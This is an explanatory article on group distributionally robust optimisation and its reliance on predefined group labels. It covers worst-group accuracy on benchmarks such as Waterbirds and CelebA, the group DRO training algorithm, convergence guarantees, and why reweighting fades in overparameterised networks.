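# Group distributionally robust optimisation and its reliance on predefined group labels

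## What is a group, and why does average accuracy hide failures?

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a machine-learning model to work on every part of its data, not just on the data as a whole. Whoever trains the model first divides the examples into groups, and the training procedure then concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Adversarial removal, which has a related aim, trains a model to discard information about one named property of the data, such as the hospital an X-ray came from. Both methods require someone to decide which groups or properties matter and label each example accordingly, and most datasets lack these labels.

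Ordinary training needs no such record. A classifier is a function $f$ that maps an input $x$, say a photograph, to a class $y$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the output is on a single example. Ordinary training adjusts $f$ to make the average loss over the $n$ training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Training a model to minimise its average loss over the training examples is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has equal weight, so a type of example that makes up 1% of the data contributes 1% of the terms in the average, and a model can do badly on it without raising the average loss much.

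A shortcut, or spurious correlation, is a link between the class and some other property that holds in most of the training data but not in general. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, collect cases from earlier work. Image classifiers have recognised horses by a copyright tag and wolves by the snow behind them. A pneumonia detector relied on markings specific to each hospital, which correlated with how common pneumonia was there. When several cues predict the class, neural networks tend to fit the simplest one, which may be a watermark rather than the features of a lung. Developers normally take their validation and test data from the same collection as the training data, so the shortcut holds there too, and the score stays high until the model is used on data from somewhere else.

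### A worked example

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one shortcut in isolation. They cut birds out of photographs, sorted them into waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) and landbirds (everything else), and pasted each bird onto a background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of the waterbirds on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

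The class here is the kind of bird. The background is the attribute, a property of an example other than its class. A group is one combination of class and attribute, so two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. In general, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ classes and $|\mathcal{A}|$ attribute values make $|\mathcal{Y}| \times |\mathcal{A}|$ groups. The minority groups are those in which the usual link between class and attribute does not hold.

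| Group | Training images | Share | Accuracy of a background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% |

*ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without labels, gives the same four counts. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) gives them too, but with the names of the birds and of the backgrounds swapped. That looks like a mistake, since Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset, identify the group of 56 as waterbirds on land.

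The last column of the table is calculated for a classifier that outputs "landbird" for any forest background and "waterbird" for any water background, whatever the bird. It is right on 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 images, or 95.0%, and wrong on the other 240. Its accuracy is also 95.0% within each class, with 3,498 of 3,682 landbirds and 1,057 of 1,113 waterbirds correct. The zeros appear only when the images are split by both class and background.

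A rival classifier that uses the bird itself might be right 93% of the time in each of the four groups. It would be better for almost any practical purpose, but its average accuracy is two points lower, so anyone ranking models by average accuracy on data like these would reject it. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model classifies least accurately, reverses the ranking because it is 93% for this classifier and 0% for the other.

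Real networks fall somewhere in between. An image network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with ERM had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but its accuracy in the worst group was 60.0%. Training accuracy did not reveal this gap, because the network had fitted practically every training image in every group. Idrissi and colleagues attribute the gap to the network using the shortcut wherever it works and memorising the exceptions, which does not help it classify a new waterbird on land.

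The 97.3% also depends on how the groups are weighted. In the Waterbirds test set, half the birds of each class appear on each background, so a plain average would give the background-only classifier 50%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set, which would give the same classifier 95.0%. The same shortcut can therefore look harmless or disastrous, depending on the mix of groups that the average assumes.

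Worst-group accuracy also misses some failures. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets. They point out that the measure amounts to recall, the share of a class's true members with a given attribute that the model correctly identifies. It leaves out precision, the share of a model's predictions for a class that are correct. On the datasets they plot, models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-case precision. For a chest X-ray classifier, that could mean fewer missed patients in the worst-served group and more false alarms elsewhere.

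### The other benchmark datasets

CelebA and MultiNLI also recur in this literature. CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities. The class is whether the hair is blond, the attribute is gender as the dataset records it, and the smallest group is 1,387 blond men. MultiNLI has 206,175 training pairs of sentences in the split that Sagawa and colleagues made. The model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", and the smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains one of these words and follows from the first.

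CivilComments is a dataset of comments on online articles. The version in *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets whose training and test data differ, has 269,038 training comments. Each comment is classed as toxic or non-toxic, and its attributes record which of eight demographic identities it mentions. Eight identities and two classes give 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. Some comments mention none. Idrissi and colleagues train group DRO on a coarser version with a single yes-or-no attribute for "mentions any of the eight". Its smallest group is the 12,731 toxic comments that mention none of them. Yang and colleagues use a third version, with 148,304 training comments and a smallest group of 1,003, so CivilComments results in different papers may be based on different data.

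CivilComments also shows why researchers define groups by both attribute and class instead of by attribute alone. A classifier could be equally accurate on comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people, yet wrongly flag harmless comments in one set and miss toxic ones in the other. Koh and colleagues split each identity by toxicity to measure these two kinds of error separately.

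Waterbirds is an extreme case among the four. The background nearly determines the class, with landbirds in 98.4% of the forest pictures and waterbirds in 85.2% of the water ones. In MultiNLI, 76.1% of the pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7.1% of pairs contain such a word, by a count from the published group sizes. In CelebA, gender predicts hair colour mainly for men, since 98.0% of men are not blond but most women are not blond either. A classifier that output "blond" for every woman and "not blond" for every man would score just 55.1%, low enough to reveal the problem. More commonly, a network uses gender as one cue among several and can still score well on average while misclassifying many of the blond men.

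### Where group labels enter

A group label records which group an example belongs to. Group DRO requires a label for every training example because its training objective uses the loss for each group. Other methods train without group labels. *Just Train Twice* (2021), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, first trains a model briefly with ERM, then trains another with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong, on the guess that many of these come from minority groups. Papers often describe such a method as working without group labels, which is accurate for the training objective.

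Developers usually train a network many times with different learning rates and other hyperparameters, stop at different points, and keep the version that does best on validation data. This is called model selection. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each method and dataset, and kept the setting and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set, a measure that requires group labels. When they selected *Just Train Twice* models by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 19.7 points, averaged over the four benchmarks. Yang and colleagues later found that selecting by accuracy on the worst class, which requires no group labels, reduces worst-group accuracy far less. Model selection therefore does not depend entirely on group labels, but the dependence is easy to overlook in a paper's main claim.

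Even with group labels, model selection can rest on very few examples. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images. If Sagawa and colleagues had drawn it at random from data with the training proportions, it would have held about 14 waterbirds on land, and misclassifying one more of them would have lowered that group's accuracy by about seven points. Instead, they split each class evenly between the two backgrounds, which they could do only because they were creating the images. They say that a typical validation set would be skewed like the training set, and that they expect tuning to be harder and noisier with such a set. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the skew in a study designed to resemble medical work with little data, and report that the scarcity of minority examples made model selection unreliable.

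Evaluation needs group labels too. In the hardest setting that Yang and colleagues consider, the attribute is unknown in both the training and validation data but known in the test set, because worst-group accuracy can't be computed without it. Someone with no group labels can run a label-free method, but can't directly check whether it helped the group it was meant to help.

### New proportions and new domains

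The examples so far assume that the model will meet the same groups in use as in training, only in different proportions. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift and distinguish it from domain generalisation, where the model meets data from a source that was absent from training. A domain is such a source, for instance one hospital or one camera. They write the training distribution as a mixture of domains,

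$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d,$$

where $P_d$ is the distribution of data in domain $d$ and $q_d^{\text{train}}$ is its share. The test distribution has the same form with different shares $q_d^{\text{test}}$. Under subpopulation shift, every domain with a positive share at test time also has a positive share in training, and researchers usually report accuracy on the worst one. Under domain generalisation the test domains have a training share of zero, and the usual figure is average performance on the new data.

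One dataset in *WILDS* has patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals, and the task is to spot tumours in patches from a hospital that is not in the training set. Hospitals stain their slides differently, and earlier work on similar data suggests that staining is the main source of variation between hospitals. Another *WILDS* dataset has photographs from 323 automatic wildlife cameras, with separate cameras for training and testing, so the light, the angle and the mix of animals all change.

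How group labels can help depends on which of these problems one has. If a training set includes 56 waterbirds on land, a method can give those images more weight, but it can't do so if there are none. Labels recording which hospital each slide came from may still help a model learn to ignore what varies between hospitals, but no training loss measures whether this will work at a sixth hospital. Some tasks combine the two problems. In a dataset of satellite images, Koh and colleagues train on images from before 2013 and test on images from 2016 onwards, while also seeking good accuracy in each of five world regions that appear in both periods.

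### Who draws the groups, and what it costs

A photograph has many attributes, and the people who build the dataset or train the model choose which of them define the groups. Sagawa and colleagues describe this choice as a way to use prior knowledge of shortcuts. The choice can also depend on practical constraints. For CivilComments, Koh and colleagues merged the original labels for Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist and other religious identities into one category, "other religions", to get groups large enough to measure. They dropped mentions of psychiatric illness because there were too few. For MultiNLI, Idrissi and colleagues kept the list of four negation words, which they call limited, so that they could compare their results with earlier ones.

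The work needed to get group labels varies widely. Waterbirds needed no extra labelling because its builders chose each background themselves. In MultiNLI, a program can assign the labels by searching for four words. The hospital or camera that a file came from is usually recorded with it. For CivilComments, several crowdworkers had to read each comment and vote on which identities it mentioned, and the original dataset contains about 1.5 million further comments with toxicity labels but no identity labels. In medicine, the annotator may have to be a specialist, and Delzer and Bender conclude that labelling groups by hand is often infeasible.

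Sometimes the attribute needed to define a group is unavailable. The CivilComments labels record whom a comment mentions but not who wrote it, which may be unknowable for anonymous comments. A classifier that treats some group of commenters unfairly could therefore pass every test on this dataset. The law can also restrict the use of an attribute. Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, religious belief or health, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Someone worried about unequal performance would often want to define groups by these attributes.

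## How does group DRO use group labels?

Group DRO narrows an older and more general method, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). ERM treats the training data as a fair sample of what the model will meet later. DRO starts instead from an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$, a collection of distributions that the test data might follow, and minimises the expected loss under the worst of them:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(\theta)$$

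Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_Q(\theta)$ for its expected loss on examples drawn from $Q$. If the real test distribution belongs to $\mathcal{Q}$, the model's expected loss on it can't exceed this worst case. Choosing $\mathcal{Q}$ is difficult because a set that is too small leaves out the real test distribution, while one that is too large makes training account for distributions that will never occur.

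### Why a general uncertainty set is too broad

Without group labels, the usual uncertainty set is a ball around the training distribution $P$, containing every distribution whose divergence from $P$ is at most some radius $\delta$. A common measure is an f-divergence, $D_f(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_P[f(Q/P)]$, where $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$. Choosing $f(r) = r \log r$ gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. On a finite training set, each distribution in this ball corresponds to a set of weights on the individual examples, with an average weight of 1. The worst-case distribution shifts weight towards the examples with the highest loss, as far as $\delta$ allows.

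Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that letting an adversary reweight individual examples achieves very little in classification when the goal is a low error rate. A misclassified example counts as 1 and a correct one as 0, so the adversary can do no better than spread the extra weight evenly over the errors. The worst-case error rate then depends on how many examples are misclassified, not on which ones. It therefore ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that classifiers tie once the worst case reaches 100%.

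For example, one of the two imaginary Waterbirds classifiers from the previous section uses only the background and is wrong on 5% of the training images, while the other uses the bird and is wrong on 7%. If the adversary can pick any fifth of the data, the worst fifth for each classifier includes all its errors, so the worst-case error rates are 5/20 = 25% and 7/20 = 35%. The background-only classifier still has the lower rate. Letting the adversary pick a smaller share raises both rates but never reverses their order.

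In practice people train with a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, because error counts are hard to optimise. Hu and colleagues show that this doesn't fix the problem. Any stationary point of training against an f-divergence ball is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. The steeper loss makes training more sensitive to outliers, and in general it still steers the model towards the classifier that is best for the training distribution. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues object to arbitrary subsets of text on similar grounds in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019). They argue that the worst subset would consist of the hardest and strangest sentences, so they define their uncertainty set over topics instead.

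### What the groups change

Both papers respond by restricting how the test distribution may differ from the training distribution. Group DRO, in the form that Sagawa and colleagues use, assumes a subpopulation shift among $m$ groups. If $P_g$ is the distribution of group $g$, the uncertainty set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

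On Waterbirds, the adversary sets four group weights instead of 4,795 weights for individual photographs. It cannot single out blurred or mislabelled photographs, because raising the weight of one waterbird on land raises the weight of all 56.

The set is still wide in that it contains distributions far from the training data. One of these consists entirely of waterbirds on land, a group that makes up only 1.2% of the training images. Its KL divergence from the whole training set is $\ln(4795/56) \approx 4.45$. A KL ball large enough to include it would also include the uniform distribution over any other 56 training images, whereas the group labels specify which 56 matter.

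The worst mixture is always a single group. Fix the model and write $L_g$ for its expected loss on group $g$. The loss under a mixture is the weighted average $\sum_g q_g L_g$, and a weighted average can't exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_g q_g L_g \;\le\; \max_g L_g \sum_g q_g \;=\; \max_g L_g$$

Putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss reaches this bound. With group losses of 0.1, 0.4, 1.2 and 0.2, for instance, equal weights give 0.475 and no set of weights gives more than 1.2. The search over infinitely many mixtures therefore reduces to a comparison of $m$ numbers. On a training set with $n_g$ examples in group $g$, the group DRO objective is

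$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,\in\, g} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i))$$

Group DRO does not weight groups by their share of the training data, so the 56 waterbirds on land count for as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land. An example's group label determines which of the $m$ averages includes its loss. The label is not an input to the model, so nobody needs to know a new image's group to classify it.

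Under this objective the Waterbirds classifier that uses the bird finally comes out ahead, as it does when one ranks by worst-group accuracy.

### The training algorithm

One could recompute every group's loss after each change to the model and then train only on the worst group, but this is slow on a large dataset, and the worst group may keep changing. Oren and colleagues had used an algorithm that selected the worst topics at each step, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and adjusts the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

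1. Pick one of the $m$ groups at random, each with probability $1/m$, and then pick a training example $(x,y)$ from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\, \ell(\theta;(x,y)))$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size. The higher the loss, the more the weight grows.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell(\theta;(x,y))$, an ordinary gradient step scaled by the group's new weight.

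The algorithm uses the group labels twice, first to draw an example and then to choose which weight to update and apply. The first use balances the groups. Each group has the same chance of selection, so the algorithm draws any given waterbird on land about 62 times as often as any given landbird on land. The weights $q_g$ then adjust for how hard each group is for the current model, which depends on more than the group's size. In practice, Sagawa and colleagues use small batches of examples and add momentum to the model's updates. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer to run than ordinary training.

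The arithmetic is easier to follow in a full-batch version, which Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) set out in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*. In this version, every group's weight changes at each step according to that group's average training loss. Take four groups with equal weights, the losses from the example above and a step size of 0.5:

| Group | Loss | Starting weight | exp(0.5 × loss) | Weight after 1 step | Weight after 10 steps |
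|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.051 | 0.20 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.221 | 0.23 | 0.018 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.25 | 1.822 | 0.35 | 0.972 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1.105 | 0.21 | 0.007 |

The four multipliers add up to 5.200, and 1.822/5.200 = 0.35. The last column assumes the losses stay the same for ten steps, which makes each weight proportional to $\exp(0.5 \times 10 \times \text{loss})$. Group C then has 97% of the weight, so the model trains almost entirely on that group. With a step size of 0.01, ten steps would raise group C's weight only from 0.25 to 0.27, so the step size controls how closely training approaches using only the maximum group loss.

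Only differences between the losses matter here. Adding 1 to all four would multiply every weight by the same factor, which step 3 would cancel.

In real training, the losses change. As group C gains weight, the model improves on it, perhaps at the expense of the others, until another group has the highest loss and starts to gain weight. Because each weight reflects the sum of a group's past losses, the weights can settle only if all the groups that keep some weight have the same loss. The weight of an easy group falls towards zero. A group that is hard for any model, for example because its images are ambiguous, would keep gaining weight to no benefit. Oren and colleagues deal with this by subtracting an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty from its loss.

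### What the convergence guarantee covers

Sagawa and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best achievable worst-group loss, provided that the loss is convex in the parameters. A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never dips below the graph, which rules out separate valleys where training could get stuck. Suppose the loss also lies between 0 and $a$, changes at a rate of at most $b$, and the parameters stay within distance $c$ of zero. After $T$ steps, take the average of all the parameter values along the way. The expected gap between its worst-group loss and the best possible one is at most

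$$2m\,\sqrt{\frac{10}{T}}\;\sqrt{a^2 \log m + b^2 c^2}$$

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The factor $m$ in front is a bigger problem. Under this bound, the number of examples needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum grows like $m^2 \log m/\epsilon^2$, so doubling the number of groups more than quadruples that number.

Later work removed most of this inefficiency. Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, draw groups in proportion to their current weights instead of uniformly, and they report an error bound smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{m}$. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $m/\epsilon^2$ examples. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found a gap in the argument for the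 smaller error bound. The argument covers group weights fixed in advance, but the worst group depends on the model the algorithm produces. Their own algorithms need about $m \log m/\epsilon^2$ examples, which is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. One draws an example from every group at each step. The other draws a single example and uses a method from the theory of multi-armed bandits, the problem of choosing between options when you can learn their payoffs only by trying them.

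Zhang and colleagues also question the assumption that an algorithm can draw unlimited fresh examples from every group. If group $i$ has only $n_i$ examples, the simple approach stops when the smallest group runs out, so every group gets only the accuracy that the smallest group's size allows. They instead give each group its own scale factor and draw larger batches from the larger groups. Under suitable conditions, the error for group $i$ then shrinks like $(\log m)/\sqrt{n_i}$, as long as $n_i$ is no more than the square of the smallest group's size. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 examples, so this result covers groups of up to 3,136 examples, which includes every Waterbirds group except the largest.

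Neural networks don't meet the convexity condition, and there is little theory for models that don't. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* that most guarantees for DRO apply only to convex problems. They prove one for a non-convex model, but the model is a single artificial neuron, and the result depends on conditions on the inputs in every group. Their algorithm gets within a constant factor of the lowest possible worst-group loss, plus a small error, even if some class labels are arbitrarily wrong. For image networks with millions of parameters, the evidence that the group DRO algorithm works comes from experiments.

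### What happens when the network fits every training example

All these results concern how well training minimises the objective, but a model can minimise the worst-group loss on its training data and still do badly on new examples from the worst group. This happens easily in overparameterised networks, which have far more parameters than training examples and can fit every example.

Losses are never negative, so if the average training loss is zero, the loss in every group must be zero too. A network with zero training loss is therefore optimal for both ERM and group DRO. During training, when every group's loss is close to zero, every multiplier $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$ is close to 1, so the group weights barely change. The gradients are also close to zero, so the group weights have little effect on the network's updates.

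Sagawa and colleagues tested this with the image network ResNet50 on Waterbirds and CelebA, and with the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They started from networks pretrained on large general datasets. Under default settings, both methods reached at least 99% training accuracy in the worst group on all three datasets. They then repeated the comparison with two kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. First, they strengthened the L2 penalty, a term $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ that discourages large parameters, by raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and to 0.1 on CelebA. Second, they stopped training early. They trained the image networks for one pass through the data, instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and BERT for 3 passes instead of 20.

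| Setting | Dataset | Average test accuracy, ERM | Average test accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group test accuracy, ERM | Worst-group test accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Waterbirds | 97.3% | 97.4% | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Default | CelebA | 94.8% | 94.7% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Default | MultiNLI | 82.5% | 82.0% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 95.7% | 96.6% | 21.3% | 84.6% |
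| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 95.8% | 93.5% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 93.8% | 93.2% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 94.6% | 91.8% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

On CelebA, using group labels made no difference to worst-group test accuracy under default settings, but raised it by nearly 49 points with a strong L2 penalty. The penalty keeps the network from fitting every training example, so the training objective determines which examples it gets wrong. Under ERM, these errors were concentrated in the small group, and worst-group training accuracy fell to 40.4%, while group DRO kept it at 93.4%. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new photographs.

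Sagawa and colleagues write that group DRO brought no improvement over ERM under default settings, but their results for Waterbirds show a gain of 16.9 points. Regularisation also made ERM worse on the image datasets, so comparing group DRO with ERM under the same regularisation overstates its advantage. On Waterbirds, group DRO with a strong penalty beats ERM with the same penalty by 63.3 points, but it beats the default ERM model by only 24.6.

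The right kind of regularisation also varies. For BERT on MultiNLI, stronger L2 penalties did not help and only early stopping did. Choosing the kind of regularisation is therefore part of model selection, which also uses the group labels.

### Allowing for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalise worse than large ones. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong L2 penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Equal training losses would therefore lead to unequal test losses. Sagawa and colleagues correct for this by adding a term to each group's loss before taking the maximum:

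$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \left\{ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\,\in\, g}\ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \right\}$$

The term roughly estimates how much higher the loss will be on new data. Its form comes from learning theory, where bounds on this gap typically shrink with the square root of the number of examples. The developer chooses the constant $C$ by validation.

With $C = 2$, the best value found for Waterbirds, the term is $2/\sqrt{56} \approx 0.27$ for waterbirds on land and $2/\sqrt{3498} \approx 0.03$ for landbirds on land. The two groups therefore count as equally bad in training when the loss on waterbirds on land is about 0.23 lower than the loss on landbirds on land. Worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has 1,387 images, worst-group accuracy rose only from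 86.7% to 87.8%. At $C = 4$, the correction on Waterbirds was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

Like plain group DRO, the adjustment needs a limit on how closely the network fits the training data. It only adds a constant to each group's loss, which doesn't change that loss's gradient. If the training losses have all vanished, the adjusted objective therefore still provides no gradient to train the model.

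### When fixed weights would do the same job

Group DRO adjusts the weights on groups during training. In importance weighting, an older technique, the developer instead chooses the weights once, for example in inverse proportion to group size, and minimises the weighted average loss.

For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting does reach the group DRO solution, as long as the possible parameters form a closed, bounded and convex set. Their proof treats training as a game in which one player picks the parameters to lower the loss and the other picks the mixture to raise it. With convex losses it makes no difference who moves first:

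$$\min_\theta \max_Q \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)] \;=\; \max_Q \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]$$

Here $z$ is a single example. The game therefore has a pair $(\theta^*, Q^*)$ where neither player gains by changing only its own choice, so the group DRO solution $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss under the fixed mixture $Q^*$.

To illustrate those weights, suppose there is one parameter, $\theta$, and two groups with losses $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(\theta-1)^2$. The larger loss is minimised where the two are equal, at $\theta = 2/3$, where both are 0.44. Minimising the equally weighted average instead gives $\theta = 0.8$, which raises the first group's loss to 0.64 and lowers the second's to 0.16. Weights of 2/3 on the first group and 1/3 on the second bring the solution back to $\theta = 2/3$. These weights depend on how steeply each loss changes at the solution,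 not on the sizes of the groups, so they aren't known before the solution is found.

For non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted average gives the group DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two data points and one parameter between 0 and 1. A compromise value of the parameter keeps both losses to at most 0.6. Whatever the weights, the weighted average is lowest at one of two other values, where one data point has a loss of 1.0. In an average, a large enough gain on one point can offset a large loss on the other, whereas group DRO minimises the larger loss. Weighting by group size is therefore a heuristic for neural networks, although in their tests it came within six points of group DRO on the two image datasets.

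### Why reweighting can fade as training goes on

Fitting every training example is a problem for fixed weights too. Byrd and Lipton, in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), gave classes different weights, in ratios from 1:256 to 256:1, across several datasets and types of network. The weights had a large effect early in training, but with enough further training the effect disappeared for most of the ratios. An L2 penalty restored part of the effect, but dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. This is awkward for developers, because the influence of the weights then depends on the strength of a penalty that has no obvious connection with them.

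Zhai and colleagues give the most general explanation, which covers any method that, at each step, weights the training examples and updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO are all such methods. In group DRO, an example in group $g$ has weight $q_g/n_g$.

Their argument is easiest to see for a linear model with more parameters than examples, trained on squared error. Each update has the form

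$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta\sum_{i=1}^n q_i^{(t)}\, x_i\,\big(\langle\theta^{(t)},x_i\rangle - y_i\big)$$

so it changes the parameters by some combination of the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$. However many updates there are, the total change from the starting point is still a combination of those $n$ inputs. Fitting all the targets exactly means satisfying $n$ equations with $n$ unknown coefficients, and if the inputs are linearly independent there is only one solution. Every weighting that drives the training error to zero must therefore end at the same model. The weights change the route and the speed but not the destination.

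Zhai and colleagues check this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converge to the same parameters. They extend the result to very wide neural networks, where the difference between the reweighted model's outputs and the ERM model's shrinks towards zero as the width grows. The proof assumes that the weights settle at positive values and the learning rate is small. Regularisation changes this conclusion only if it is strong enough to noticeably lower performance on the training data.

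For classification, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, attribute the fading effect of the weights to the solution that gradient descent tends to reach when many would fit. According to Zhai and colleagues, Xu, Ye and Ruan prove that a linear classifier converges to the same boundary with or without weights, the one with the widest margin between the classes.

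The title of Zhai and colleagues' paper is broader than its theorem. The theorem applies to training that continues indefinitely without strong regularisation, and for networks it assumes an idealised, extremely wide architecture. The regularised runs by Sagawa and colleagues mostly fall outside those conditions. On CelebA, for example, the strong penalty lowered group DRO's average training accuracy from 100.0% to 95.0%. Waterbirds fits the theory less well, since group DRO kept an average training accuracy of 99.1% under the strong penalty and still did far better than ERM. Group DRO also outperformed ERM there in the default run, after 300 passes through the data. Real networks can evidently stay away from the theoretical limit for a long time.

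Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that discarding majority examples achieved low minority error in large networks, whereas giving minority examples more weight did not. They also found that making a network larger could raise its error on minority groups even as average error fell. They trace this to overparameterised models, which tend to prefer solutions that require memorising fewer examples. On Waterbirds, a network that relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 exceptions among 4,795 images, and giving those images more weight doesn't change their number. If only 56 images are kept from each group, the background is wrong for 112 of the remaining 224, so relying on it saves no memorising. The drawback is that most of the training data go unused.

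### Recent changes to the objective

Several researchers have since changed the objective while still taking the groups as given. One concern is that minimising the maximum loss lets a single unusual group determine the whole solution. Soma and colleagues cap the weight that any group can have. With a cap of $1/k$, training minimises the average loss of the $k$ worst groups. For the four losses in the worked example and $k=2$, that average is (1.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.8. Cao and colleagues allow a penalty on unequal group weights. With no penalty, their objective is plain group DRO, and a heavier penalty moves the group weights closer to equal.

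These versions still assume that each group will look the same at test time as in training. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, drop that assumption. ("Ambiguity set" is another name for the uncertainty set.) They point out that a small sample of a minority group may represent the group poorly. Their uncertainty set therefore has two levels, which cover changes in the proportions of the groups and changes within each group:

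$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{\sum_g \beta_g Q_g \;:\; \beta_g \ge 0,\; \sum_g \beta_g = 1,\; W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le \epsilon_g \Big\}$$

$W_\infty$ is a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the examples of one distribution must move to turn it into another. An f-divergence would be of little use within a group, because it could only reweight the 56 waterbirds on land already in the training set. A Wasserstein distance also allows for birds that are similar but not identical to those 56. Jo and colleagues measure similarity by the network's internal features just before its final layer, and they never let an example change class. The radius is $\epsilon_g = \epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, so the distributions of smaller groups can shift further. On Waterbirds, the smallest group's radius is about eight times the largest group's.

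Training follows the algorithm described earlier, except that before updating the group's weight, it shifts the example's features by at most $\epsilon_g$ in the direction that raises the loss. The rest of the step uses the shifted features. Unlike the $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ adjustment, this shift changes the gradient as well as the ranking of the groups.

To test the new method, Jo and colleagues altered the minority groups of existing datasets. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training set wear no glasses and those in the test set all wear them. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was 59.8% on this version and 89.3% on the original, while the new method scored 72.1% on this version and 90.4% on the original. In their version of Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land are waterfowl such as mallards in the training set and seabirds in the test set. Group DRO scored 91.7% on this version and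 the new method scored 93.7%.

Oddly, both Waterbirds figures are higher than those on the original dataset, which lacks the shift. Jo and colleagues attribute this to three species wrongly labelled as waterbirds in the original dataset. With those labels corrected, both methods score higher without the shift, at 94.1% for group DRO and 95.1% for their method.

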